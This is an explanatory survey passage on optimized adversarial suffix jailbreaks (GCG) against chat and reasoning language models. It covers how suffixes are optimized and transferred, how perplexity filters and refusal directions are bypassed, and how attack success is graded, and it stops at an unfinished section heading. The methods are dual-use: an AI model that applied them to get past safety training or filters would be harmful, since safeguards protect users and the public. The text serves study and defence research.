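# Optimized adversarial suffixes against reasoning language models

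## What is an optimized adversarial suffix, and what does a reasoning model do differently?

An optimized adversarial suffix is a short string of tokens, usually gibberish, that an algorithm finds and an attacker appends to a request so that a safety-trained language model complies instead of refusing. Tokens are the units a model reads and writes, such as words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Researchers first made the technique work reliably on chat models in 2023, with an algorithm named Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Those models began answering immediately, whereas the reasoning models that developers have released since late 2024 write out their working first. Researchers have been testing whether that working gives any protection.

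### Refusal and the first few words

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, then picks one and appends it. Its early words therefore become part of the input for its later ones. A base model, which has only been trained on large amounts of text, will often answer a harmful question much as it answers any other. Developers then train it to refuse, partly by having it imitate example refusals and partly by rewarding the kind of answer that human raters prefer.

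Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that this training mostly changes the opening words of a reply. They gave 330 harmful instructions to two small open models. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma-7B used a single stock opening in 96.7%. Then they took the base versions of both models, which had no refusal training, and forced each reply to start with a refusal phrase. The Llama base model's rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase, and Gemma's fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. A base model has already learned from ordinary writing that an opening refusal tends to be followed by more refusal.

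Qi and colleagues started a safety-trained model's reply with the opening tokens of a harmful answer and let the model continue. As they added more of these tokens, the rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%. They also compared the probabilities that versions of the model with and without safety training gave to each token of a harmful answer. These probabilities differed sharply for the first few tokens and much less after that.

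Their explanation is mostly about what training data contains. People who write example refusals don't start with harmful instructions and then refuse, so the model gets no practice at stopping partway through a harmful answer. And once a model reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely generates harmful text that the reward process could penalize. This weakness comes from common training methods, and other methods can reduce it. Qi and colleagues got better resistance by training on answers that start badly and then turn into refusals. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged training schedule suppressed unsafe tokens about 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method at positions 20 to 100 of the reply.

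### How GCG finds a suffix

If refusal depends so heavily on the opening, an attacker only has to change the opening. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, built GCG on that idea. They chose a target string for each request: a few opening words in which the model agrees and restates what the user asked for. The algorithm then looks for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin with those words. Write x for the request, s for the suffix and t for the target string. The quantity to minimize, the loss, is

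L(s) = −log p(t | x, s)

where p(t | x, s) is the probability that the model, having read the request and the suffix, produces exactly the target. Since the model writes token by token, this probability is a product of one factor for each target token, and the loss is a sum:

L(s) = −log p(t₁ | x, s) − log p(t₂ | x, s, t₁) − … 

The loss is about 6.9 when the target has a probability of one in a thousand, and falls to about 0.7 when the probability is one in two. The formula doesn't cover the harmful content itself, so the attacker hopes that a model that starts by agreeing will go on to provide it.

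The target restates the request so that the model agrees to that request and not to a different one. If Zou and colleagues had targeted only an agreeable first word, the search could have succeeded with a suffix instructing the model to ignore the question and do something harmless.

Minimizing L is difficult because text is discrete. An attacker can change an image's pixels by tiny amounts and measure how the loss changes, but tokens can't be adjusted gradually. Testing every possible single-token replacement is also impractical, since each position in the suffix could hold any of tens of thousands of tokens and each test requires running the model. GCG works around this by repeating two steps many times.

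The first step uses the gradient to shortlist promising replacements for the token at each position in the suffix. The algorithm represents each suffix token as a long row of zeros with a single one marking the token in use, and treats the entries as if they could vary smoothly. The gradient of the loss with respect to this row then estimates, for every token in the vocabulary, how much the loss would fall if that token replaced the current one. These estimates are rough, because a gradient describes only small changes and swapping a whole token is a large one, but they are good enough for a shortlist.

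In the second step, GCG draws a random sample of single swaps from the shortlists, runs the model on each candidate suffix, and computes the true loss. The candidate with the lowest loss becomes the new suffix, and the two steps repeat. The method is called "greedy" because it always takes the best candidate in the sample, and "coordinate" because it changes one position at a time. An older method, AutoPrompt, differed mainly in choosing the position to change in advance, whereas GCG compares candidates from all positions. With the same amount of computation, GCG found inputs that made Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, produce an exact harmful string in 88% of cases, against 25% for AutoPrompt.

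The suffix looks like gibberish because the loss contains no term for readability, which *A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025) gives as the reason that learned suffixes carry no concrete meaning. Zou and colleagues noticed exceptions. Although their search started from an arbitrary string, one of the suffixes contained a readable fragment asking for the request to be restated in agreeable terms, which is roughly the search's objective in English.

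The loss is an imperfect stand-in for what an attacker wants. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Say No*, sampled suffixes along a GCG run and found that the one with the lowest loss did not succeed on the most requests. They attribute this to how the loss weights the target's tokens. For example, if a target has ten tokens, one suffix might give the first token a probability of 0.02 and each of the others 0.99, while another gives all ten a probability of 0.67. The two losses are practically equal, but the first suffix gets the model to open with the desired word one time in fifty, and the second two times in three. This difference matters because an attack's success depends heavily on how the response opens.

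### White-box, universal and transferred

GCG needs the model's weights to compute gradients, which makes it a white-box attack, one that uses the model's internals and not just its replies. Anyone can run it on a model with published weights, but people outside the company can't run it directly on a model offered only through a paid service.

A universal suffix works for many different requests. To find one, Zou and colleagues summed the losses and gradients over a set of training requests, adding each new request only after the current suffix had succeeded on the earlier ones. A transferred suffix is optimized on one model and then used unchanged on another, whose weights the attacker may not have. Zou and colleagues made transfer more likely by optimizing against several open models at once, reasoning that a suffix that works on all of them is less likely to depend on a quirk of one.

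White-box attacks often succeeded against the chat models of 2023. Suffixes optimized for one request each succeeded on 99% of requests for Vicuna-7B and 56% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. A universal suffix, optimized on 25 requests and tested on 100 new ones, succeeded on 98% and 84%. Oddly, the universal suffix did better than the single-request suffixes on Llama-2, perhaps because the search stalls more often when it has only one request to work from.

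The transfer results attracted more attention, because they concerned commercial products. Zou and colleagues tried their suffixes on 388 requests:

| Model | Request alone | One suffix, optimized on Vicuna and Guanaco models | At least one of several suffixes works |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
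| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

Success rates varied widely between models, and the attack rarely worked on Claude 2. Zou and colleagues warn against reading the high GPT figures as typical, because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers. Vicuna was in that sense a distilled model, a smaller model trained on the outputs of a larger one, and earlier work on image attacks had shown that adversarial inputs transfer more easily between models related in this way than between unrelated ones. Zou and colleagues also found that transfer improved during the first half of the optimization and then declined while the loss on the source models levelled off, probably because the suffix was overfitting to those models. All of these models have since been superseded, and Zou and colleagues told the companies about the attack before publishing, expecting that the printed examples would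 stop working.

### Why gibberish is easy to flag

A string that no person would write is also a string that a language model finds improbable, and perplexity measures exactly that. For a text of n tokens,

log perplexity = −(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

which is the average surprise per token. If a model gives each token of a sentence a probability of about one in twenty, the perplexity is 20. If it gives each token of a suffix one in five thousand, the perplexity is 5,000. A perplexity filter rejects any prompt that scores above a threshold.

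In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested a perplexity filter against GCG prompts on five open models. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity found among ordinary harmful requests, so none of those requests triggered the filter. It stopped every GCG prompt on four models and let 1% through on the fifth. A version that checks the prompt in short windows, so that a long fluent passage cannot offset a short stretch of nonsense, stopped those as well.

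On average, the simple filter wrongly flagged about 6% of normal instructions and the windowed one about 9%. Jain and colleagues thought that turning away roughly one honest user in ten would be untenable, so they suggested sending flagged prompts to other checks instead of discarding them. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) lists code, web addresses and mathematics as legitimate text that is likely to be flagged, because it can look improbable to a language model.

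A perplexity filter also catches only one sort of attack. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports that one flagged none of 3,000 records of fluent jailbreaks, which rely on wording and meaning instead of optimized strings. Even against suffixes, the protection is weaker than it looked in 2023. Jain and colleagues found that GCG could not keep perplexity low and still break the model, but *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) reports that suffixes adapted to the filter had perplexity well below that of natural prompts. The filter takes little compute and works well against the standard attack, but poorly against an attacker who expects it. Because it runs outside the model, its results also don't show whether the model can resist a suffix that gets through.

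### What a reasoning model writes

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out reasoning before its final answer. Early examples are OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, from Alibaba's Qwen team. An ordinary chat model's reply comes right after the request, while a reasoning model's token sequence has four parts: the request (with the suffix, if there is one), the reasoning text, a marker that ends the thinking, and the final answer.

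The model writes all of this with the same token-by-token machinery as before. Nothing else computes the answer while the reasoning scrolls past. Writing r for the reasoning text, including its end marker, and a for the final answer,

p(r, a | x, s) = p(r | x, s) · p(a | x, s, r)

A reasoning model's answer therefore depends on the request, the suffix and the reasoning it generates. Its output begins with that reasoning, whose length isn't known in advance, and the point where an ordinary model would refuse or agree comes afterward. GCG's target string was designed for a reply that starts immediately.

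Developers produce this behaviour mainly by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a problem many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how DeepSeek first trained a version of its model, R1-Zero, with rule-based rewards for reaching a correct result and for enclosing its reasoning between markers. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the released model went through a later round of reinforcement learning meant to make it more helpful and harmless and to improve its reasoning. A model like this has had refusal training in some form, but it has also had a lot of practice at working at length towards whatever the user asked for.

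DeepSeek also distilled R1, which has 671 billion parameters, into smaller models. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes these as having 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters and building on the open Qwen and Llama families. The small ones matter for research on suffixes because their weights are public and a university laboratory can compute gradients through them.

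Access to the reasoning text varies by model. When OpenAI launched o1, the software developer Willison remarked in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that customers paid for reasoning tokens they could not see. OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, still describes this arrangement, and its *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* explains that users get only a summary, for safety. DeepSeek-R1 shows its reasoning, as do most models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. OpenRouter's *Reasoning Tokens* lists OpenAI's o-series among the exceptions. Anyone running OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models can see all of the reasoning, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes separate output channels for the reasoning and the final answer.

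The four-part picture is a simplification for some recent systems. According to OpenAI's guide, models such as GPT-5.5 can write something for the user, think again and then continue writing. Most suffix experiments put a single question to an open-weight model, and for these it is accurate enough to say that the model reasons first and then answers.

### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of requests, for which a judge finds that the model complied. The judge can be a rule, a model or a person, and a reported percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which was used.

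Refusal-phrase matching is the judge that needs the least compute. A program searches the reply for stock phrases of apology or inability and counts a success when it finds none. Many GCG studies have used it. It made sense for models that opened nearly every refusal in the same few ways, but it produces both false positives and false negatives, and Zhou and colleagues collected examples of each. The program counted as successes a reply that agreed but then refused after the point where the program stopped checking, a reply that repeated the target string without answering, and a reply that agreed and then changed the subject. It missed a reply that gave harmful instructions and only later added that the act was illegal, because it classified that remark as a refusal.

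The rule is even less reliable for newer models. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) notes that the GPT-5 series aims for "safe completions", which help as far as is safe instead of declining. Such a reply may contain neither a refusal phrase nor anything harmful. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) stopped using phrase matching for gpt-oss-20b because stock refusals rarely appeared in the model's thinking.

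The alternative is a judge that reads the content, which usually means another language model with written instructions. A well-known version comes from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. Their judge model decides whether the reply refused, then rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1,

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

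A refusal scores zero, and so does a willing reply that contains nothing useful. Souly and colleagues compared several automatic judges with human ratings of 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overrated jailbreaks by 0.48, and their own judge overrated them by 0.01. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, used the same written criteria with a different judge model, but point out that the published accuracy checks do not carry over to it. They add that a disagreement between two judges does not show which one is wrong. To find out, someone has to label the replies independently.

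With a reasoning model, the researcher must also decide which parts of the output the judge reads. Grading the final answer fits the ordinary idea of harm because the answer is the part meant for the user. But where the service displays the reasoning, the user can read that too, and *ReasoningShield* (2025) warns its judge that the reasoning may expose harmful content even when the model goes on to refuse. Under the grading rules in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a refusal in one part does not cancel harmful content in another, and a mismatch between what the reasoning concluded and what the answer did gets a separate mark. *HarmThoughts* (2026) classifies reasoning text sentence by sentence, using sixteen labels for moves towards or away from compliance. On a service that hides the reasoning, an outside tester can grade only the answer.

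Measured success also depends on the number of tries. Language models usually pick their tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can draw a refusal on one run and compliance on the next. Some studies take one reply per request, while others take several and count the request as broken if any reply succeeds. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a 1% chance per try that grows to about 60% over 90 tries. They also asked Llama-2-7B-Chat each of 50 harmful requests 100 times in its original wording, with no attack. By phrase matching, every request was broken, compared with half by their content judge and about 42% by an informal reading by hand. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) also finds that success rises with more samples,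 with most of the increase coming within a moderate number.

The 2023 transfer table already mixes conventions of this sort. Its last column counts a request as broken if any one of several suffixes works, and for PaLM 2 Zou and colleagues also checked eight replies per prompt and counted any success among them. Both choices are legitimate, since a real attacker can also try again. But a suffix that gets many tries has to be compared with a plain request that gets equally many, because otherwise part of its apparent effect comes only from the extra tries.

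A made-up example shows how much results can differ between the rules. A tester asks a reasoning model for a message that poses as a bank to collect passwords, appends a suffix, and draws five samples. In the first sample, the reasoning text plans the message in some detail, then concludes "I can't help with this". But the final answer opens by agreeing and restating the request, then gives a vague paragraph about how such messages tend to look. Samples two to four are plain refusals. The final answer in the fifth contains a complete, usable message. The tester's content judge counts a score above 0.5 as a success.

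| Rule | What the judge finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching, final answer of sample 1 | No refusal phrase | Success |
| Phrase matching, whole output of sample 1 | Refusal phrase in the reasoning text | Failure |
| Content judge, final answer of sample 1 | Specific 1, convincing 2: score 0.125 | Failure |
| Content judge, reasoning text of sample 1 | Specific 4, convincing 4: score 0.75 | Success |
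| Content judge, final answers, best of five | Sample 5, specific 4, convincing 5: score 0.875 | Success |
| Content judge, final answers, share of samples | One success in five | 20% |

The score in the fourth row also depends on how the judge reads the reasoning. Under the StrongREJECT formula, a judge that treats the closing line as a refusal must score it zero, while a judge that counts the detailed plan as compliance gives the same text 0.75. For the last two rows, if the true success rate for this prompt is one in five, a tester who draws one sample and grades its final answer will record a failure 80% of the time, while a tester who draws twenty will find at least one success about 99% of the time.

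## Why might thinking first defeat a suffix, and why might it not?

GCG breaks a chat model by changing what the model computes at the point where the request ends and the reply begins. In a reasoning model, hundreds or thousands of reasoning tokens separate that point from the final answer. The model could recover from the suffix while reasoning, or the reasoning could carry the suffix's effect into the answer. Studies of how suffixes and refusals work inside small open models support parts of both accounts.

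### What a suffix changes inside a chat model

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers, called the token's activations, encode information about that token and the text before it. Researchers can take the average difference in activations between two kinds of input, which gives them a direction in the space of activations.

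Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a direction for refusal in each of 13 open chat models. They averaged the activations near the end of the prompt for harmful instructions, did the same for harmless ones, and took the difference:

r = mean activation (harmful) − mean activation (harmless)

They could then remove this direction from any activation x:

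x′ = x − r̂ (r̂ · x)

where r̂ is r scaled to length one. With the direction removed, the models refused far fewer harmful instructions. With r added, they refused harmless ones, and Gemma-7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga can be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues then used the direction to study one adversarial suffix on Qwen 1.8B Chat, a small chat model. They took 128 harmful instructions that the model refuses and ran each one alone, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length as a control for the effect of appending any text. At the last token before the reply, the bare instructions produced strong activation along the refusal direction. The random strings barely changed this activation, but the adversarial suffix lowered it to about the level of harmless instructions.

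They traced the drop to attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, drawing more from some tokens than from others. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally drew on the harmful instruction. When the suffix was present, they drew on the suffix instead and contributed much less to refusal.

This result comes from a single suffix on a single model, and Arditi and colleagues don't claim to have a full explanation. They also note earlier work which found that suffixes leave a model's representation of harmfulness mostly intact. Both findings can be right if a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it.

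Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) examined the attention explanation on a much larger scale in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They made 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma-2-2B, each optimized on one harmful instruction, and tried them on 741 instructions. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

The researchers then blocked attention along one route at a time in 1,000 successful attacks. Nearly every attack failed when they blocked the route from the suffix to the chat template tokens, which are fixed markers between the request and the reply. Blocking the other routes from the suffix only occasionally made an attack fail. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the attacks still failed when the researchers blocked the route to the template tokens but forced the reply to begin agreeably, so blocking it did more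 than prevent an agreeable first word. Copying the attention outputs at the template tokens from a successful prompt into a failed one with the same instruction turned most of the failures into successes.

Ben-Tov and colleagues next measured how much each part of the prompt contributed to the attention output at the last template token. GCG suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much as other appended text, including handwritten jailbreaks, and the harmful instruction's contribution shrank. Suffixes that worked on more instructions tended to contribute more, but the rank correlation was 0.55 at the layer where it was strongest, so much of the variation has some other cause.

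If this account is right, strengthening the effect should produce more universal suffixes, and weakening it should protect the model. To strengthen it, the researchers added a term to GCG's loss that rewards attention to the suffix. To weaken it, they scaled down the strongest 1% of the contributions from the user's text to the template tokens.

| Model | Average universality, standard GCG | Average universality, with attention term | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, with defence |
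|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 11.2% | 20.9% | 60.0% | 9.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.1% | 9.5% | 60.0% | 23.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.1% | 38.6% | 60.0% | 16.3% |

Average universality is the share of test instructions on which a suffix works, averaged over suffixes each optimized on a single instruction. It rose by a factor of between 1.1 and about 5. The defence lowered each model's scores on tests of general ability by at most about two points. Ben-Tov and colleagues built the set of prompts behind the identical 60% starting points from suffixes of varying strength, so those figures don't measure how well GCG does in general. They also optimized the suffixes against undefended models, and an attacker who optimizes with the defence running might do better.

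None of these models reasons before it answers. In a reasoning model, the template tokens come before the reasoning text, so a suffix that dominates them strongly influences how the reasoning starts. Its influence on the answer depends on how much of the refusal decision comes later.

### Where a reasoning model refuses

In *Adversarial Manipulation of Reasoning Models using Internal Representations*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) looked for the decision to refuse or comply in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They collected the model's replies to harmful requests, scored the final answers with StrongREJECT, and kept only clear refusals (below 0.10) and clear compliance (above 0.85). A simple classifier trained on the model's activations predicted the outcome more accurately from the first 150 tokens of the reasoning than from the template tokens at the end of the prompt, where researchers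 had found a clear refusal signal in chat models.

Yamaguchi and colleagues subtracted the average activations of the complying group from those of the refusing group to get a direction in the activations for the reasoning text. They named it the "caution" direction because it was strongest where the model wrote about legal or ethical concerns. To test whether it causes refusal, they tried removing it and adding it, first at every token and then only at the reasoning tokens. The table shows average StrongREJECT scores.

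| Change to the activations | Before | Changed at every token | Changed at reasoning tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove "caution", on requests the model had refused | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Add "caution", on requests the model had answered | 0.93 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

Changing only the reasoning, and not the computation of the final answer, produced most of the effect. Removing a direction taken from the end of the prompt did almost nothing, with an average score of 0.06 after removal.

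This is good evidence that the reasoning controls refusal in this model, but the model is small, and Yamaguchi and colleagues sorted the requests roughly, classifying each from one reply. When they drew five replies per request from the unmodified model, the average score on the supposedly refused set was 0.14. They checked for side effects only by reading outputs.

Some of these findings changed when the same researchers studied four models. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) dropped the "caution" label and compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with a distilled Qwen-7B, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. For each of 2,446 prompts, they generated five separate pieces of reasoning, then five final answers from each piece. Answers varied less within one piece of reasoning than across all five, whereas the variation would be the same if a model settled on refusal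 before it started to think. Once the reasoning was fixed, the average standard deviation of the scores fell from 0.21 to 0.11 for the distilled Llama and from 0.045 to 0.003 for gpt-oss-20b. The test is informative only for requests on which a model wavers, because a model that always refuses shows no variation to explain.

To find the point where the outcome settles, one experiment cut the reasoning off after each sentence and let the model continue ten times from there, for 32 requests whose outcome depended heavily on the reasoning. In the distilled Llama, the outcome was often fixed after the first sentence. For one request about identity theft, an opening that described someone else asking the question led to refusal in all 15 continuations, while a very similar opening that treated the question as the model's own puzzle led to an average score of 0.98. The same two openings had nearly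 the same effects in the distilled Qwen-7B, with scores of 0.13 and 1.00. Other openings gave mixed results, so the first sentence doesn't always decide the outcome. In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome settled gradually over the whole of the reasoning.

Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation might explain the contrast, because copying a larger model's reasoning may pass on the form of deliberation without all of its function. They can't separate the effect of distillation from other differences, since gpt-oss-20b is also larger and OpenAI trained it to recall and apply safety policies while it reasons. This possibility matters for suffix research because much of it uses small distilled models.

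The new study also weakens the earlier claim about the end of the prompt. On 24 requests that all four models normally refuse, removing a direction taken from the end of the prompt raised the average score to 0.29 in the distilled Llama and to between 0.56 and 0.82 in the other three. In those three, removing this direction worked better than removing one taken from the reasoning. This shows that the activations at the end of the prompt, where suffixes act on chat models, already contain information that matters for refusal. It doesn't show that refusal is determined before the reasoning starts, because the researchers removed each direction at every token. Removing a refusal direction also typically reduced the models' performance on reasoning tests by 5% to 30%, far more than in chat models.

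### Why reasoning might defeat the suffix

Thinking first might defeat a suffix because reasoning models often begin by restating the question in ordinary words, usually without the gibberish, and then reason about that version of the harmful request. Sometimes the reasoning mentions the suffix too. In one example from Yamaguchi and colleagues, a distilled Qwen-14B described the appended text as jumbled and considered whether someone was trying to get past a content filter. They saw such remarks with every type of suffix they tried, but only some of the time, and they left open how much the remarks make a refusal more likely. The identity-theft openings suggest that a restatement can help the model refuse when it describes a user making a request, but it may make refusal less likely when the model restates the request as its own task.

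The distance between the suffix and the final answer might also weaken the attack. The suffixes that Ben-Tov and colleagues studied worked by dominating the tokens just before the output. In a reasoning model, the tokens just before the final answer are reasoning text and an end marker, and by then the suffix is a small and distant part of the context. It is conjecture that this would weaken the suffix, since their experiments covered only chat models. Attention can also reach any earlier token, so distance alone doesn't remove a suffix's influence.

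The argument with the most experimental support is that reasoning gives the model more chances to recover. Qi and colleagues found that an ordinary chat model rarely refuses once it has started to agree, whereas a reasoning model can still think of an objection several sentences into its reasoning. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly reasoning moves a model towards refusal. They took 100 harmful instructions that the distilled Llama refuses and steered the model, which means they pushed its activations away from refusal.

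| Reasoning text | Steering while the model writes its answer | Share of instructions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original reasoning, from a normal refusal | Yes | 39% |
| No reasoning | Yes | 70% |
| New reasoning, written under steering | Yes | 94% |
| New reasoning, written under steering | No | 48% |

Steering worked on 70% of the instructions when the model had no reasoning and on 39% when its original reasoning was in place. That reasoning came from a run that had ended in refusal, so the experiment shows that cautious reasoning can reduce the effect of steering once the model has written it, whereas a suffix affects the reasoning as the model writes it.

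Other work shows that small corrections can be enough. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) describes a monitor that inserts a short reminder when the reasoning of an image-and-text model becomes unsafe. A reminder in the first one to three steps usually led to a safe answer, and in one test the share of successful attacks fell from 63% to under 6%. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEPATH*, instead trained the distilled Llama to start its reasoning about harmful requests with a fixed eight-token safety phrase, which blocked 83% of jailbreak attempts. Researchers supplied the correction in both cases, so the results show that recovery is possible but not how often a model recovers unaided. Developers can also train models to recover unaided, as they did with the reasoning model TARS.

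### Why it might not

The suffix stays in the context while the model thinks and while it answers, so it could keep influencing the model after the reasoning ends. The last two rows of the table give some idea of how much this could add. When Yang and colleagues kept steering the model while it answered, it responded to 94% of the instructions, compared with 48% when they stopped steering but kept the reasoning. A suffix influences the model much more weakly and less directly than steering does, so the comparison is only suggestive.

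The 48% also supports a second worry, that a captured opening can steer everything after it. Only the model's own earlier reasoning was pushing it as it wrote those answers. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) similarly reports that a model started on flawed reasoning tends to follow it into a harmful answer. According to *Self-ReSET* (2026), models that can usually correct themselves may still fail on unfamiliar kinds of jailbreak. Both papers find that training on bad starts makes recovery more likely, so the opening's influence depends partly on how developers train the model. RICH, a hypothesis about when extra thinking protects a model, also ties the benefit to training data.

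Researchers have tested this step more thoroughly than most, but they wrote or chose the openings themselves, so these tests don't show whether a suffix can produce one. GCG usually optimizes a suffix to make the model start by agreeing. That target suits a chat model, but a reasoning model often starts with neutral words, and two neutral-looking sentences can lead to opposite outcomes.

Developers train reasoning models to work out what a user wants, and a model that tries to make sense of everything in a prompt may also treat gibberish as a clue or an instruction. Yamaguchi and colleagues saw models fixate on particular tokens in a suffix and answer some other question. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) reports that models can pick out irrelevant thoughts when asked to, but struggle to recover when researchers insert the same thoughts into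 their reasoning. Short irrelevant insertions distracted larger models more easily than smaller ones, and the smallest models resisted best in a jailbreak version of the test. This is decent evidence that noise can derail reasoning, but a derailed model usually gives a useless answer, which is a failure for the attacker. The idea that noise can also lead a model to answer the harmful request is still mostly conjecture.

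*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) finds that the internal refusal signal can weaken as the reasoning gets longer, so more thinking doesn't necessarily mean more chances to refuse. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) finds cases in which R1's final answer didn't follow from its reasoning, so a model could reason its way to a refusal and then comply, or the reverse.

### An example with invented numbers

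Most of the disagreement is about one step, the passage from a captured opening to a harmful answer. Suppose that a suffix captures the opening of the reasoning with probability a, meaning that the model starts to work on the harmful request as if it were an ordinary task. After a capture, the final answer is harmful with probability b. Without one, it is harmful with probability c. Then

success = a·b + (1 − a)·c

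The numbers below are made up to show how the formula behaves, with a = 0.8 and c = 0.02 in every row. The first row resembles a chat model, in which a captured opening nearly always leads to a harmful answer. In the second row, the model usually recovers from a captured opening, and in the third, a captured opening makes no difference.

| Chance of a harmful answer after capture (b) | Success on one try | At least one success in ten independent tries |
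|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 72% | more than 99.9% |
| 0.3 | 24% | 94% |
| 0.02 | 2% | 18% |

For the second row, the chance of success on a single try is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.244, and the chance of failing ten times in a row is 0.756¹⁰, or about 6%. Reasoning has cut the attack's single-try success rate by two thirds, but an attacker with ten tries still has about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. The suffix becomes useless only when b falls all the way to c, and even then an attacker who makes the plain request ten times has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once.

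Yang and colleagues' 48% is the closest thing to a measured value of b, but it comes from one distilled model that was steered rather than attacked with a suffix. The formula also treats capture as all or nothing, though a suffix that stays in the context could raise b as well as a.

The ten-try column depends on the tries being independent, but tries on the same request may not be. If a suffix always worked on 24% of requests and never on the rest, the single-try average would still be 24%, and nine more tries would add nothing. How much an attacker gains by retrying therefore depends on how much a model's behaviour varies from run to run. When Yamaguchi and colleagues gave models requests without a suffix, the two DeepSeek distilled models varied most between runs and gpt-oss-20b least.

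## Do suffixes found on ordinary models still work on reasoning models?

OpenAI has not published the weights of o1 or o3-mini, so outsiders have to attack them with suffixes optimized on other models, as Zou and colleagues did with GPT-4 and Claude in 2023. Researchers who tried this on reasoning models in 2025 got success rates from 0% to 90% with a single suffix. Some optimized text clearly transfers, but the highest rates come from prompts developed from a handwritten jailbreak rather than from GCG's gibberish. Few of the comparisons isolate the effect of reasoning.

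### Why suffixes transfer between models

GCG follows one model's gradients and its loss contains no term for transfer, so it could easily produce a suffix that exploits that model's quirks and fails on others. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied what distinguishes the suffixes that do transfer. They ran GCG on four small chat models, made 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful questions, and tried every suffix on the other 99 questions. A judge model labelled the resulting 990,000 combinations per model. In a separate check, it agreed with human raters 98.65% of the time.

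The best predictor was how far a suffix moved the model's activations away from refusal:

push = a(request) · r − a(request + suffix) · r

Here a is the activation at the end of the instruction and r is the refusal direction described by Arditi and colleagues. A suffix with a large push makes a harmful request resemble a harmless one when a chat model starts its reply. A larger push made transfer more likely in all four models. A one-standard-deviation increase multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 in Llama-3.2-1B and about 35 in Llama-2-7B. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained under 5% of the variation, so a suffix found for a question about fraud can work just as well on one about explosives.

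Most of this evidence is correlational. When Ball and colleagues added the push to GCG's loss on Llama-3.2, the share of successful combinations rose from 1.38% to 2.14%, a small gain in the expected direction.

They also saw that suffixes from Llama-3.2, which resists attacks fairly well, transferred better to the more compliant Qwen-2.5-3B than Qwen's suffixes did to Llama. *Snare* (2026) likewise found that, of three open source models, Llama-3-8B produced the suffixes that transferred best to other architectures. A natural explanation is that a suffix strong enough to get past a resistant model is more than strong enough for a weaker one. The pattern has exceptions, one of which appears below.

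None of the four models is a reasoning model. If the account extends to reasoning models, a suffix should transfer when refusal depends on the activations at the end of the prompt. That dependence varied among the four reasoning models that Yamaguchi and colleagues studied, so some may be more exposed than others. Training can also prevent transfer when no reasoning is involved. In the *Snare* experiments, suffixes optimized on a base model did not work at all on a version of the same model lightly fine-tuned as part of a defence.

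### IRIS and refusal suppression

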